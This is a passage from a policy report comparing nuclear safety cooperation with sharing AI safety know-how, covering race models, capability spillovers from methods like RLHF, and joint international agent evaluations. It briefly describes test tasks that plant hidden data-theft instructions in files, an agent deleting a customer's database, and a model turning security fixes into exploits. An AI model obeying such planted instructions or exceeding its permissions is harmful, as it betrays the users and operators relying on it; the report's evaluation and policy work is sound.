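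WANO began with exchange visits and by pairing plants in different countries. Its main tool is now the peer review, which it first tried in 1992. Engineers from other plants visit a site, compare what they see with WANO's written standards, and report strengths and areas for improvement. The standards cover matters such as equipment reliability and how staff learn from past incidents. A review of Russia's Kursk plant took two weeks. At the Rovno plant in Ukraine, a team found seven areas for improvement and planned to return two years later to check progress, according to World Nuclear News' *Ukraine applauds WANO's pilot cross-centre review at Rovno*. Peer review is a good way to pass on tacit knowledge because experienced operators watch a crew at work, and the reviewers also take ideas back to their own plants.

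WANO keeps the results confidential. Jeffrey Ding, whose work on warhead locks is discussed above, defends this in an interview with Schmidt Sciences, which funds his research on cooperation over risky technologies. He argues that the operator of a badly run plant will show its figures to other operators only if the public won't see them. In his view, private shaming has worked better than public shaming in these industries.

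The drawback is that outsiders cannot check whether reviewed plants improve. WANO had been operating for more than twenty years when three reactors melted down at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011. Afterward, it began reviewing plants every four years instead of every six, and it now gives each member's chief executive a number ranking the company's performance, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*.

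WANO can't raise a plant's insurance premium or close the plant, but in the United States insurance has reinforced peer pressure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes WANO's American counterpart, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Plant owners must belong to it to buy insurance from the industry's own insurer, and its inspections influence their premiums. A federal regulator provides a further check.

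### China's safety record

Ding found that China has a remarkable safety record in both nuclear power and civil aviation, and often leads the world on the usual measures, although many people expect accidents in a country that builds quickly and lacks a free press. When the American aviation regulator was helping India improve its safety regime, it held up China as a model. An airliner crash in March 2022 killed 132 people, but it was China's first major airline crash in more than eleven years. No Chinese power reactor has had a serious accident, but most of them started up after 2010, so there has been less time for one to happen.

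Pan writes that in 1981 the United States began helping China build its civilian nuclear safety regulation nearly from scratch. China's first power reactor started up a decade later. By the late 1980s Chinese specialists were spending months or years at the American nuclear regulator and national laboratories. They then took senior posts at home and introduced American practices. Of all the nuclear cases, this one has the clearest link between foreign teaching and what the recipient did.

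It is unclear how much of China's safety record foreign help explains. Newer reactor designs and ample money must have helped too, and World Nuclear News' *China issues white paper on nuclear safety* reports that the government lists international cooperation as only one of eight pillars of its safety system. Foreign help also seems to work only when a government wants to use it. Russia was one of the two main recipients of American reactor aid and hosts one of WANO's four regional centers, yet in 1999 experts ranked it last for progress.

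Recipients may also need to adapt what they learn. American pilots and technicians report mistakes because the system protects them when they do. Chinese aviation workers feared punishment for reporting, so China added penalties for failing to report, according to Ding's interviews. Both countries ended up with rigorous reporting.

The wider relationship gave China a good deal of reactor technology. Westinghouse sold China the AP1000, a modern reactor, and China now operates more of them than the United States does. American prosecutors accused Chinese hackers of breaking into Westinghouse, and officials feared that China would use civilian technology in naval reactors. In 2018 the United States heavily restricted nuclear exports to China. But the disputed technology came through sales, joint research and alleged theft, so there is little reason to blame the training of safety regulators.

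### What sanctions do to safety

Sanctions give some idea of what happens when countries withhold help. In *Do sanctions spell disaster?*, McLean and Whang (2020) argue that companies under sanctions sell less and so run their factories less, which reduces the chances of an accident, but also cut safety to save money. They conclude that accident damage rises under sanctions in nondemocratic countries and does not change in democracies. They attribute the difference to voters, who can more easily remove politicians for neglecting safety in democracies, giving those governments a stronger reason to enforce the rules.

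McLean and Whang (2021) argue in *Economic Sanctions and Government Spending Adjustments* that sanctions can push governments to cover lost revenue by taking money from low-priority items, and they use disaster preparedness as their example.

These findings are a limited guide to safety aid. Countries under sanctions often have other troubles, such as war or bad government, that could cause accidents anyway. A few disasters can account for most of the total damage from accidents, and nondemocratic governments have reasons to hide their accidents. Trade sanctions also take away much more than a refusal to share know-how does.

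*Dying for Globalization?* (Blanton and Peksen, 2017) found that industrial accidents were also more likely in countries with more globalized economies between 1971 and 2012. This result and the one on sanctions could both be right. Trade may cause more accidents by creating more industry, while sanctions make accidents worse by leaving existing industry with too little money for safety.

Iran's airlines are the best-known case. USA Today (2018) reported that sanctions kept Western manufacturers from selling Iran aircraft and crucial spare parts, leaving it with one of the world's oldest fleets and a poor safety record. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Aviation Accidents Aren't Caused by U.S. Sanctions*, written after a helicopter crash killed Iran's president in 2024, attributes the country's air accidents to mismanagement and corruption. Both explanations may be right if, as McLean and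 Whang argue, sanctions do the most harm where the government neglects safety. The NATO Association of Canada reported that the interim nuclear deal of November 2013 allowed Iran spare parts and safety inspections for its airliners, so negotiators evidently thought the parts mattered.

The Kursk plant is a smaller case that more closely resembles withholding know-how. The EBRD's agreement with Russia made the plant's operating licenses depend on safety assessments. GAO reported that by 2000, American sanctions on a Russian organization had stalled the assessment of one reactor. The plant kept operating, so the sanctions delayed a study of its dangers without reducing them.

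### How far AI developers meet the same conditions

Reactor operators gain directly from safety, because an accident can destroy a plant worth billions and even a brief shutdown costs money. Operators also seldom compete across borders, so a French operator can help a Chinese plant without losing customers to it. Like reactor operators, AI developers fear that one company's disaster will discredit all of them, but they compete for many of the same customers.

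A more reliable reactor mostly produces more electricity, which neighboring states have no reason to fear. The same kind of improvement in AI may produce a more capable model, which they might have reason to fear.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that writers on AI are quite optimistic about borrowing from nuclear safety regulation, for instance by making developers show that certain risks stay below a set level. But AI regulators are newer and less experienced than nuclear ones. Inspectors can visit a reactor, and its design changes slowly, whereas a developer can replace an AI model within months of an inspection. The Lithuanian case is also a warning about relying on a single number for risk.

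Even reactor accidents are only partly visible. Swedish instruments detected Chernobyl's fallout before Moscow announced the accident, but GAO noted in a 1990s audit that the public had no access to information on the severity of incidents at foreign reactors. A harmful act by an AI system can be harder to spot, since it may look like a user's mistake or an ordinary cyberattack. Ding adds that AI has had no disaster like the one that led reactor operators to found WANO. But AI developers who keep good records can learn from smaller failures in a way that reactor operators cannot, by running the same model on the same task a thousand times and seeing how often it fails.

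## Which AI safety know-how also makes AI more capable

Some AI safety methods also make a model more capable, because they make it safer by making it better at doing what people ask. Other kinds of safety help have no such effect. The risk of a capability gain depends mostly on which practice the donor shares, and partly on how far behind the recipient is. In nuclear safety, by comparison, teaching a reactor crew Western maintenance methods could, at worst, keep a bad plant open for longer.

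### Four research areas compared

Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of AI safety research by how risky it would be for geopolitical rivals to work on them together. They gave each area four ratings, one each for the risk that joint work would advance AI capabilities everywhere, improve the rival's capabilities relative to the leader's, expose sensitive information, or give a hostile partner an opportunity to do harm.

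| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival | Exposes sensitive information | Opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

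Protocols are best suited to sharing because they record what both sides already know. Their main drawback is that states and companies sometimes push for standards that favor their own products.

Verification mechanisms let an outsider check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Checking a claim doesn't improve the system, and the two sides can agree in advance on what to check. Bucknall and colleagues compare such an agreement to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. But a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification may reveal properties its developers did not know about, and an inspector in a data center may notice how the owner protects the site. A partner could also hide a flaw in the checking tool and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and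 colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

The nuclear record gives some reason to doubt the good rating for verification. American and Russian laboratories worked well together on warhead safety but struggled to prove that a warhead was gone, which required more revealing measurements. The rating is easier to accept for claims about computing power than for claims about what a model contains.

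Infrastructure means shared computers and software. A computing cluster built for safety experiments can also be used to train a model for cyberattacks, although partners who share the cluster have a better chance of noticing this. Sharing evaluations carries a moderate risk of exposing secrets because tests for biological, nuclear or cyber dangers draw on specialist knowledge.

No rating in the table is higher than moderate, and Bucknall and colleagues say that rivals need not avoid the two riskier areas. The ratings are their judgments, not measurements. They left the benefits for later research, which limits what a donor can conclude from the ranking. For example, if sharing a rulebook prevents one accident and causes none, while sharing a set of tests prevents ten and causes three, the donor should share the tests.

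### Reports, release rules and security

The four areas are also broad. "Evaluations", for example, covers tests for biased answers and tests of whether a model can write malware. For each practice, a donor can ask whether the recipient could use it to train a model. The recipient could do so if the practice is a training method or produces a score that training can raise.

Incident reports do not help anyone build a stronger model. When a company reports that its AI agent deleted a customer's database, the recipient learns what the agent had permission to do, what went wrong and how staff noticed. Bucknall and colleagues point out that existing public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so reports of incidents that never reached the news would add a good deal of information.

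An incident report can be dangerous because it may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. Software security has the same problem, and AI has made it worse. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, describes an experiment with the Firefox web browser. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before users receive the update that contains them. An AI model, GLM 5.3, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A company that shares incident reports should therefore hold back the technical details until the fix has reached users.

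Release procedures set out which tests a model must pass, who can delay its release, and what happens if a result crosses a set limit. A recipient learns from them how to organize the work, but not how to make a model more capable. Much of this is already public. Several leading developers have published safety frameworks, and Chinese developers have signed voluntary commitments drawn up by a government think tank. A clear procedure might speed up a release if the company had been improvising, but one that gives someone real power to delay a release will usually slow it down. The exact limits are the sensitive part, because a rival could use them to work out when the developer would stop and give it a chance to get ahead.

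Weight security is even less useful for building models, and may slow research slightly because engineers can't copy the weights to their own machines. Bucknall and colleagues cite cryptography as a precedent, where countries agreed on common standards through an international body but kept their own implementations private. As with guards at nuclear sites, the donor has to keep more secret.

### Tests that can train a model

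A state that receives tests for dangerous capabilities learns which tasks separate a harmless model from a dangerous one. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a numerical test could guide someone who wants to build a model with the capability it measures.

A shared test does more to help the recipient make its model more capable if it can be graded automatically. Suppose a donor shares 500 hacking tasks, each in a mock network that records whether the model broke in. If the recipient's model succeeds in 2% of its attempts, running each task 100 times produces 1,000 successful break-ins, which the recipient can use to train the model to repeat what worked. It can then score the retrained model on the same tasks and repeat the process. A virology exam that biologists have to grade by hand is much less useful for this, because grading 50,000 answers would take years.

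The donor can lower this risk by sharing only a description of the tests, or a small sample, and keeping the automatic grader to itself. It could also run the tests itself and send the recipient the results. Either way, the recipient learns less about how to write good tests of its own, which it will need when its next model can pass the old ones.

Tests can also affect capability even when no one misuses them. Developers compete for high scores on well-known benchmarks, so they put more effort into whatever those benchmarks measure. Bucknall and colleagues note that this could be an advantage if the benchmark measures safety.

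### Drawing out a model's full ability

A safety test is misleading if the model could have done better with a different prompt or better tools. Testers therefore use elicitation, a set of techniques for getting a model's best performance. Elicitation is the part of evaluation most likely to make AI more capable, because techniques that improve a model's performance for testers will usually improve it for customers too.

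The best-known example is an instruction to "think step by step". In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues (2022) added such a sentence to a set of arithmetic problems, and the share that one OpenAI model solved rose from 17.7% to 78.7% without any retraining. Developers have since built the idea into their products, and Bucknall and colleagues mention that some reasoning models include the instruction in their standing prompts.

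Another simple technique is to let the model attempt a task repeatedly. If a model completes a hacking task in one attempt out of ten on average, it will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. Testers also give models software tools or train them briefly on similar tasks. The donor's advantage is largely its tacit knowledge of which combinations of these techniques work on a particular kind of task.

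But withholding elicitation methods is also risky, because a recipient that tests its models badly will underestimate them and may release one that can do more harm than it realizes. The donor has to weigh this against the risk of making a foreign model slightly stronger. Sharing simple techniques is an easy choice because they are already public or soon will be. The choice is harder for a method that the donor discovered recently and uses in its own products.

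### Training on human feedback

Methods that shape a model's behavior carry the greatest risk of also making it more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's output steer its training. Safety researchers did much of the early work. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two short video clips looked more like a backflip. The researchers wanted a way to give machines goals that are hard to write down.

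OpenAI then applied the method to GPT-3, its largest language model at the time, which it had trained to predict the next word in a text. GPT-3 knew a great deal but often failed to do what users asked. Given a question, it might continue with more questions. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI produced a more obedient version, InstructGPT:

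1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's responses to the same request, and a separate model learned to predict their rankings.
3. OpenAI trained the first model to produce responses that the ranking model scored highly.

People preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT was also safer in some respects. On tasks where a model should use only the text it is given, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

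People preferred the small model because it was better at using its knowledge to answer the question, though it contained no more knowledge than the large one. The training lowered scores on some standard tests of language ability until OpenAI mixed in some of the original kind of training. A strict definition of capability might therefore exclude much of the improvement, but it would still matter to commercial and military users, who have little use for a model that doesn't follow instructions.

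Training the largest InstructGPT model on human feedback also took less than 2% of the computing power that GPT-3 had needed. A foreign company that already had a large unrefined model could have used the method to turn it into a good product with little extra computing power. The method differs in this way from a warhead lock, which does not increase the warhead's explosive power.

Critics can add that the same approach led to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022 and which set off much of the present commercial race. But other companies were already training models to follow instructions by simpler means, so withholding this method might have delayed the race by only a few months. The case shows that safety research can produce a large capability gain, but it is weaker evidence about what would have happened without the research.

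Some methods of shaping a model's behavior don't make it more useful. Training a model to refuse requests for help with a nerve agent, for example, makes it less useful to some customers without improving it for others. A donor could share examples of requests to refuse, and of harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse by mistake, without revealing its general training methods.

### Do safety and capability scores rise together?

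Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure the overlap between safety and capability. They combined the results of dozens of models on ordinary benchmarks into a capability score for each model, then checked how closely that score tracked the model's results on safety benchmarks. Many safety benchmarks measured largely the same thing as the ordinary ones. More capable models did better on tests of truthfulness and moral judgment, for example, while results on some tests of social bias had much less to do with capability. More capable models were also more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

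These correlations are limited evidence for a donor, because they compare different models and the donor needs to know what one method does to one model. Large models have learned more facts and so give fewer false answers, which is enough to make truthfulness and capability rise together. A method that trains a model to express uncertainty would also raise its truthfulness score, but without teaching it any facts. The study also predates models that reason at length before answering, for which the pattern may differ.

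A better check is to train two copies of the same model, one with the safety method and one without, and compare them on ordinary work such as programming and science questions. If the scores are nearly equal, the method is unlikely to make models more capable directly. Most developers would want to run this comparison anyway, to make sure the method doesn't damage their product.

### When a safety gain turns into speed

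Safety help that doesn't make AI more capable can still speed up a race if it makes rushing less dangerous. *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research* (Trager and colleagues, 2022) describes the model behind Modeling Cooperation's web app, in which competitors trade part of a safety improvement for better performance. A simpler model makes it easier to see when this happens.

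In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams choose in each round whether to work safely or unsafely. Unsafe work is faster, and teams divide the market in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe team may have a disaster and lose everything it has gained. In a simplified, single-round version, suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100 and unsafe work is three times as fast. Without a disaster, an unsafe company gets 75 and a safe rival gets 25, while two companies that work at the same speed get 50 each. The table gives expected gains after allowing for disasters.

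| Chance of disaster from unsafe work | Gain from unsafe work against a safe rival | Gain from safe work against a safe rival | What the companies do | Risk of disaster for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 50 | Both work safely | 0% |
| 40% | 45 | 50 | Both copy what they expect of the other | 0% or 40% |
| 20% | 60 | 50 | Both work unsafely | 20% |
| 2% | 73.5 | 50 | Both work unsafely | 2% |

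A new method that cuts the danger of unsafe work from 60% to 20% leads both companies to rush, which takes each from no risk to a 20% risk. Each company's expected gain also falls from 50 to 40. A method that cuts the danger to 2% leaves only a small risk, even though both companies rush. If the companies had already been working unsafely, any improvement would have helped.

At 40%, the outcome depends on trust, because each company does best by matching what it expects its rival to do, whether that is working safely or rushing. A donor might then achieve more with an agreement and a way to check it than with another safety method.

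Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied a richer version, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and share the risk of a disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports their finding that a race continues indefinitely if the risk is low and is ruled out if the risk is high. It also cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), who found that an industry with a fixed amount of resources puts more of them into speed when they are divided among more companies. Help that turns a distant follower into a serious competitor could have that effect.

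### When test results make a race worse

Evaluations produce information about who is ahead, which can change how carefully everyone works. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2016) is the best-known model of this problem. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model as follows. Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Teams also dislike losing to each other, and bitter enemies consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

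Suppose two bitter enemies know each other's ability, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the laggard will choose one just under 0.2 and win. If the leader chooses 0.3, the laggard could draw level only by giving up safety altogether, which would make a disaster certain. So the leader chooses 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. In this model, a lead of 0.6 would reduce the risk to 40%, so help that accidentally halved that lead would raise it to 70%.

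If neither team knows its own ability or the other's, and every level between 0 and 1 is equally likely, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50%. Publishing test results for both teams lowers the risk if one team turns out to lead by more than 0.5, and raises it if the lead is smaller. The lead is smaller three times out of four, and the average risk rises to 67%.

The average is the same if each team learns only its own ability. This is awkward for anyone who teaches evaluation methods, because a company learns how strong its AI model is even from a private test. But the theoretical model leaves out the main purpose of dangerous-capability tests, which is to find dangers the developer did not know about. A company that discovers its AI model can help design a virus has a new reason to slow down, and no team in the theoretical model makes a discovery like that. Real companies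 also have a fair idea of their own strength before any donor helps them measure it.

A narrower gap can also lower the risk. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard that catches up sometimes stops cutting corners on safety, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a narrower gap leads the leader to start. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers some support for focusing on the laggard. The experiment varied the risk that players faced across three treatments, and players who were behind chose unsafe development more often. However, this was a game, and the leaders had no billion-dollar product to protect.

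*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, examines how such information affects races between states. The effect depends largely on whether the rivals are trying to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, presumably because a firm that slows down can't tell whether its rival has done the same. Companies that have agreed to slow down need test results to keep their agreement, though such results can intensify a race where no agreement exists.

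### Safety evidence that developers withheld

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research. Even a company that wants outsiders to check its safety may withhold evidence that a competitor could use, as Anthropic did in November 2026.

Anthropic gave METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, access to internal data so that it could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found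 most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR had kept the right to say that there were redactions, and published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

A committee of the British House of Commons later asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter, the company's head for the UK and Ireland refused to supply the full report but accepted that the omissions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this "a trade-off" (White, 2026).

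Anthropic's reason is plausible. If competitors saw evidence that a particular way of using AI had doubled the speed of research, they would know to copy it, much as French engineers learned from negative guidance which designs to pursue. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. They have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself says had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have read it differently, so the redactions are a bigger problem than they would be for a simple measurement.

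The second case came a month later. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the American government, but withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact times of discovery. They said the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. They urged everyone to switch to those standards and moved up their own deadline to the first half of 2027.

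A bank in Brazil or a ministry in China can act on this warning without knowing how to break anything. The companies could give the warning without revealing the method because a replacement based on different mathematics already existed. Without that replacement, defenders would have needed the details to design a repair.

A government that was unsure whether to look for such weaknesses still learns from the warning that they exist and that AI can find them. It can also leave the post-quantum standards out of its search. Soviet engineers learned something similar when American officials publicized the warhead locks, but this helped them protect their own weapons. The exact discovery times might have revealed how hard the search was. Anthropic and OpenAI accept that others may find the same weaknesses, which is a good argument for warning people early.

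Anthropic sometimes publishes its methods. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Publication helped cryptographers and put nobody at immediate risk, because neither attack affected any system in use.

### What a three-month lead is worth

A leaked method matters less if the recipient could soon get the same capability from an open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, and the gap grows by a day each day until the next open release.

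The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Epoch AI uses its own index of general capability, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

| What is measured | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General index, best open model | 93 days | Raschka |
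| General index, best American open model | 177 days | Raschka |
| General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Secret benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The gap may be larger on secret benchmarks because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimates probably understate somewhat how far the open models lag. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

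If safety help accidentally gives a developer one month of progress, the leak hardly matters when that developer is a year behind the frontier, because it could gain about nine months by downloading Kimi, an open-weight model. The company that makes Kimi has no better model to download. One month of progress would close about a third of its gap to the frontier, and if it published its next model's weights, everyone else would share the gain. The short lag between open-weight models and the frontier is therefore a good reason to worry less about helping weak developers, but not about helping the strongest followers.

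Downloading a model also doesn't teach anyone how to build the next one. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full recipe for its training data. Help with training methods can therefore remain valuable to a recipient that already has a strong model for free.

How much a three-month lead matters also depends on the speed of progress. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a three-month lead means tasks about one and a half times as long. If progress were twice as fast, the same lead would mean tasks more than twice as long. A leak that saves a competitor a fixed amount of time would then matter more, which supports Anthropic's caution about evidence on research speed.

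The leading open-weight developers are also the companies whose safety matters most to outsiders, because they can't withdraw a dangerous model once people have downloaded it and so must find any problems before release. Sharing good tests with them is worth some risk of making their models more capable. The case is weaker for hacking tests with automatic graders, because open models are still further behind in cyber capability.

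## AI evaluation tools and tests shared across borders

Governments and companies already share many AI evaluations and the software that runs them, and most of this material is publicly available. The effects of this sharing are harder to trace than those of nuclear assistance, because donors of nuclear assistance usually chose their recipients, while someone who publishes a test online does not.

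### Free software for running tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. A tester supplies the tasks, chooses the tools the model may use and sets the scoring rules. Inspect then runs the model through the tasks the same way each time and logs every step. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests in subjects such as programming and reasoning.

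The UK government predicted when it released Inspect that the tool would lead to better safety testing and more secure models. The first prediction has some support. According to AISI, the safety organization Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and gave up its own software, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR, the evaluator that studied Anthropic's research speed, built its testing platform on Inspect, and other governments use it too. But these users were already testing models, so Inspect saved them work but wasn't the reason they started. Evidence that Inspect has made any model more secure is much harder to find, partly because developers can download it without telling anyone.

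In 2026 AISI added an Engineering Playbook, which covers the equipment and working practices needed to run testing software. It explains, for example, how to isolate an agent that runs untrusted code and how to host the largest open-weight models. AISI says that teams have usually had to work this out from scratch. The Playbook is an attempt to write down this tacit knowledge, but a small team will still need the computers to apply it.

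### Ten governments that test together

AISI also belongs to a network of government institutes that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its *Mission Statement*, the members promised to cooperate on research, testing and guidance, and hoped to spread the benefits of AI to countries "at all stages of development". In late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a refocusing and names the UK as coordinator.

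The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. In 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose a benchmark, draw out a model's full ability and keep proper logs.

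The network has published three joint tests. The United States, the UK and Singapore led the first, a pilot in November 2024. For the second, in 2025, members translated more than 6,000 prompts to see whether models' safeguards hold in different languages (*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

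### The third test from start to finish

Every member except the United States took part in the third test. Singapore led one half, on whether agents leak private information or help with fraud, and the UK led the other, on hacking. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, explain that the purpose was to learn how to test agents, and they do not name the models. Singapore's half went as follows:

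1. The institutes assembled 156 tasks in English, mostly from public benchmarks, and 132 simulated tools for the agents to use. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks.
2. They translated everything into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.
3. Singapore ran two models on its own platform, a large closed one and a smaller open-weight one. Each attempted the tasks once in each language.
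4. Two other models graded the attempts. Staff at the institutes graded them as well, on sheets that left out the models' verdicts.
5. Each institute analyzed its own languages, and Singapore led the overall analysis.

Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed by refusing. Others were harmless but sent the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to steal data, and the agent had to ignore that instruction. A third kind left out something important, such as which of two people with the same name should receive an email, so a careful agent would ask.

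The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. In the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversation, the best pass rates were around 99%. Agents may well be less safe than chatbots, but these figures exaggerate the difference because an agent also failed the test if it did not complete a harmless task. This happened in about 30% of such tasks in English.

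The automatic graders were unreliable. The better one's verdicts differed from people's on 15% to 36% of attempts, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and they usually erred by being too lenient. A developer who relies on an automatic grader in those languages could think its agent is much safer than it is. Sharing this warning helps other testers without making anyone's model stronger.

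The institutes also varied the test. France tried another model and simpler grading instructions. South Korea changed the randomness of the larger model's answers, which made no significant difference. It also found that larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones.

In the hacking half, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two sets of puzzles, with ten attempts at each puzzle. The choice of puzzle set affected the results far more than changes to the agents' instructions or tools. On the harder set, one model reached its text limit in about 81% of its failures, but doubling the limit hardly helped. On the easier set, each model had mixed results on roughly half the puzzles, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, so a tester who tries once can easily miss an ability. Five attempts were nearly as reliable as ten. An experienced tester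 may already know these things, but without shared results a new institute would have to spend money to learn them.

### Who got to run the models

The members did very different jobs. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares their roles in all three exercises. The table lists the main documented roles in the third exercise.

| Member | Leaks and fraud | Hacking |
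|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran the main tests | – |
| UK | – | Led and ran tests |
| EU AI Office | – | Ran tests |
| Australia | Checked grading in English | Ran tests |
| France | Supplied tasks and ran a variation | – |
| South Korea | Ran variations and checked grading in English | Helped with analysis |
| Japan | Checked grading in English | – |
| Canada | Translated and graded | Helped with analysis |
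| Kenya | Wrote tasks, translated and graded | Helped with analysis |

Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. In the second, it only graded and analyzed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, it wrote tasks about phishing and impersonation, and its staff are credited as co-authors. But Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks and supplied the scoring rules, and no report describes Kenya running a model itself. Adan and colleagues conclude that an institute does not gain the ability to carry out an evaluation just by taking part in one.

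Kenya may have preferred this division of work. Poverty cannot fully explain why Kenya has no documented model runs, because Canada has none either, and published reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Still, Kenya probably learned more about writing and grading tests than about running them. In the nuclear cases, Russian engineers learned to monitor warheads by building and testing their own system. Adan and colleagues similarly recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test.

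They also studied twelve African evaluation projects. Only two were highly independent, and both controlled their own computing resources for as long as their funding lasted. One of these, a South African project on detecting sentiment in text, had no outside funding and relied on volunteers, so a useful evaluation need not be expensive. The South African company Lelapa AI used free computing credits from Microsoft both to train a small language model and to test it. That model is not a concern, but a donor who pays for computing meant for testing may also be paying for training.

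### What developers did with shared policies

Companies mainly share their policies by publishing safety frameworks, in which they explain how they will test for dangerous abilities and respond to the results. Anthropic published one in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025.

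Among the less advanced signatories, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates kept the promise. Zhipu, the only Chinese signatory and the maker of the GLM models, missed the deadline. Naver and G42 had earlier frameworks to learn from, so sharing probably influenced what they wrote, but the public promise better explains why they published anything. G42 also had reason to appear careful because it wanted American permission to buy advanced chips.

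In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia published a Chinese AI safety framework. It covers many of the same dangers as Western frameworks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The similarity suggests that Chinese researchers read Western work, but they might have chosen the same dangers without it. China's rules already required developers to test public chatbots for banned content before release, so some testing would have happened without a foreign example. Even so, only five of the ten leading developers that Concordia checked had recently reported any safety test results.

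The Chinese company DeepSeek offers clearer evidence of outside influence. When it submitted a paper on its R1 model to the journal Nature, reviewers objected that the paper said too little about safety tests. DeepSeek added a section describing its tests and comparing R1 with rival models, and Nature published the paper in September 2025. Most published frameworks can't be linked to a specific change like this one.

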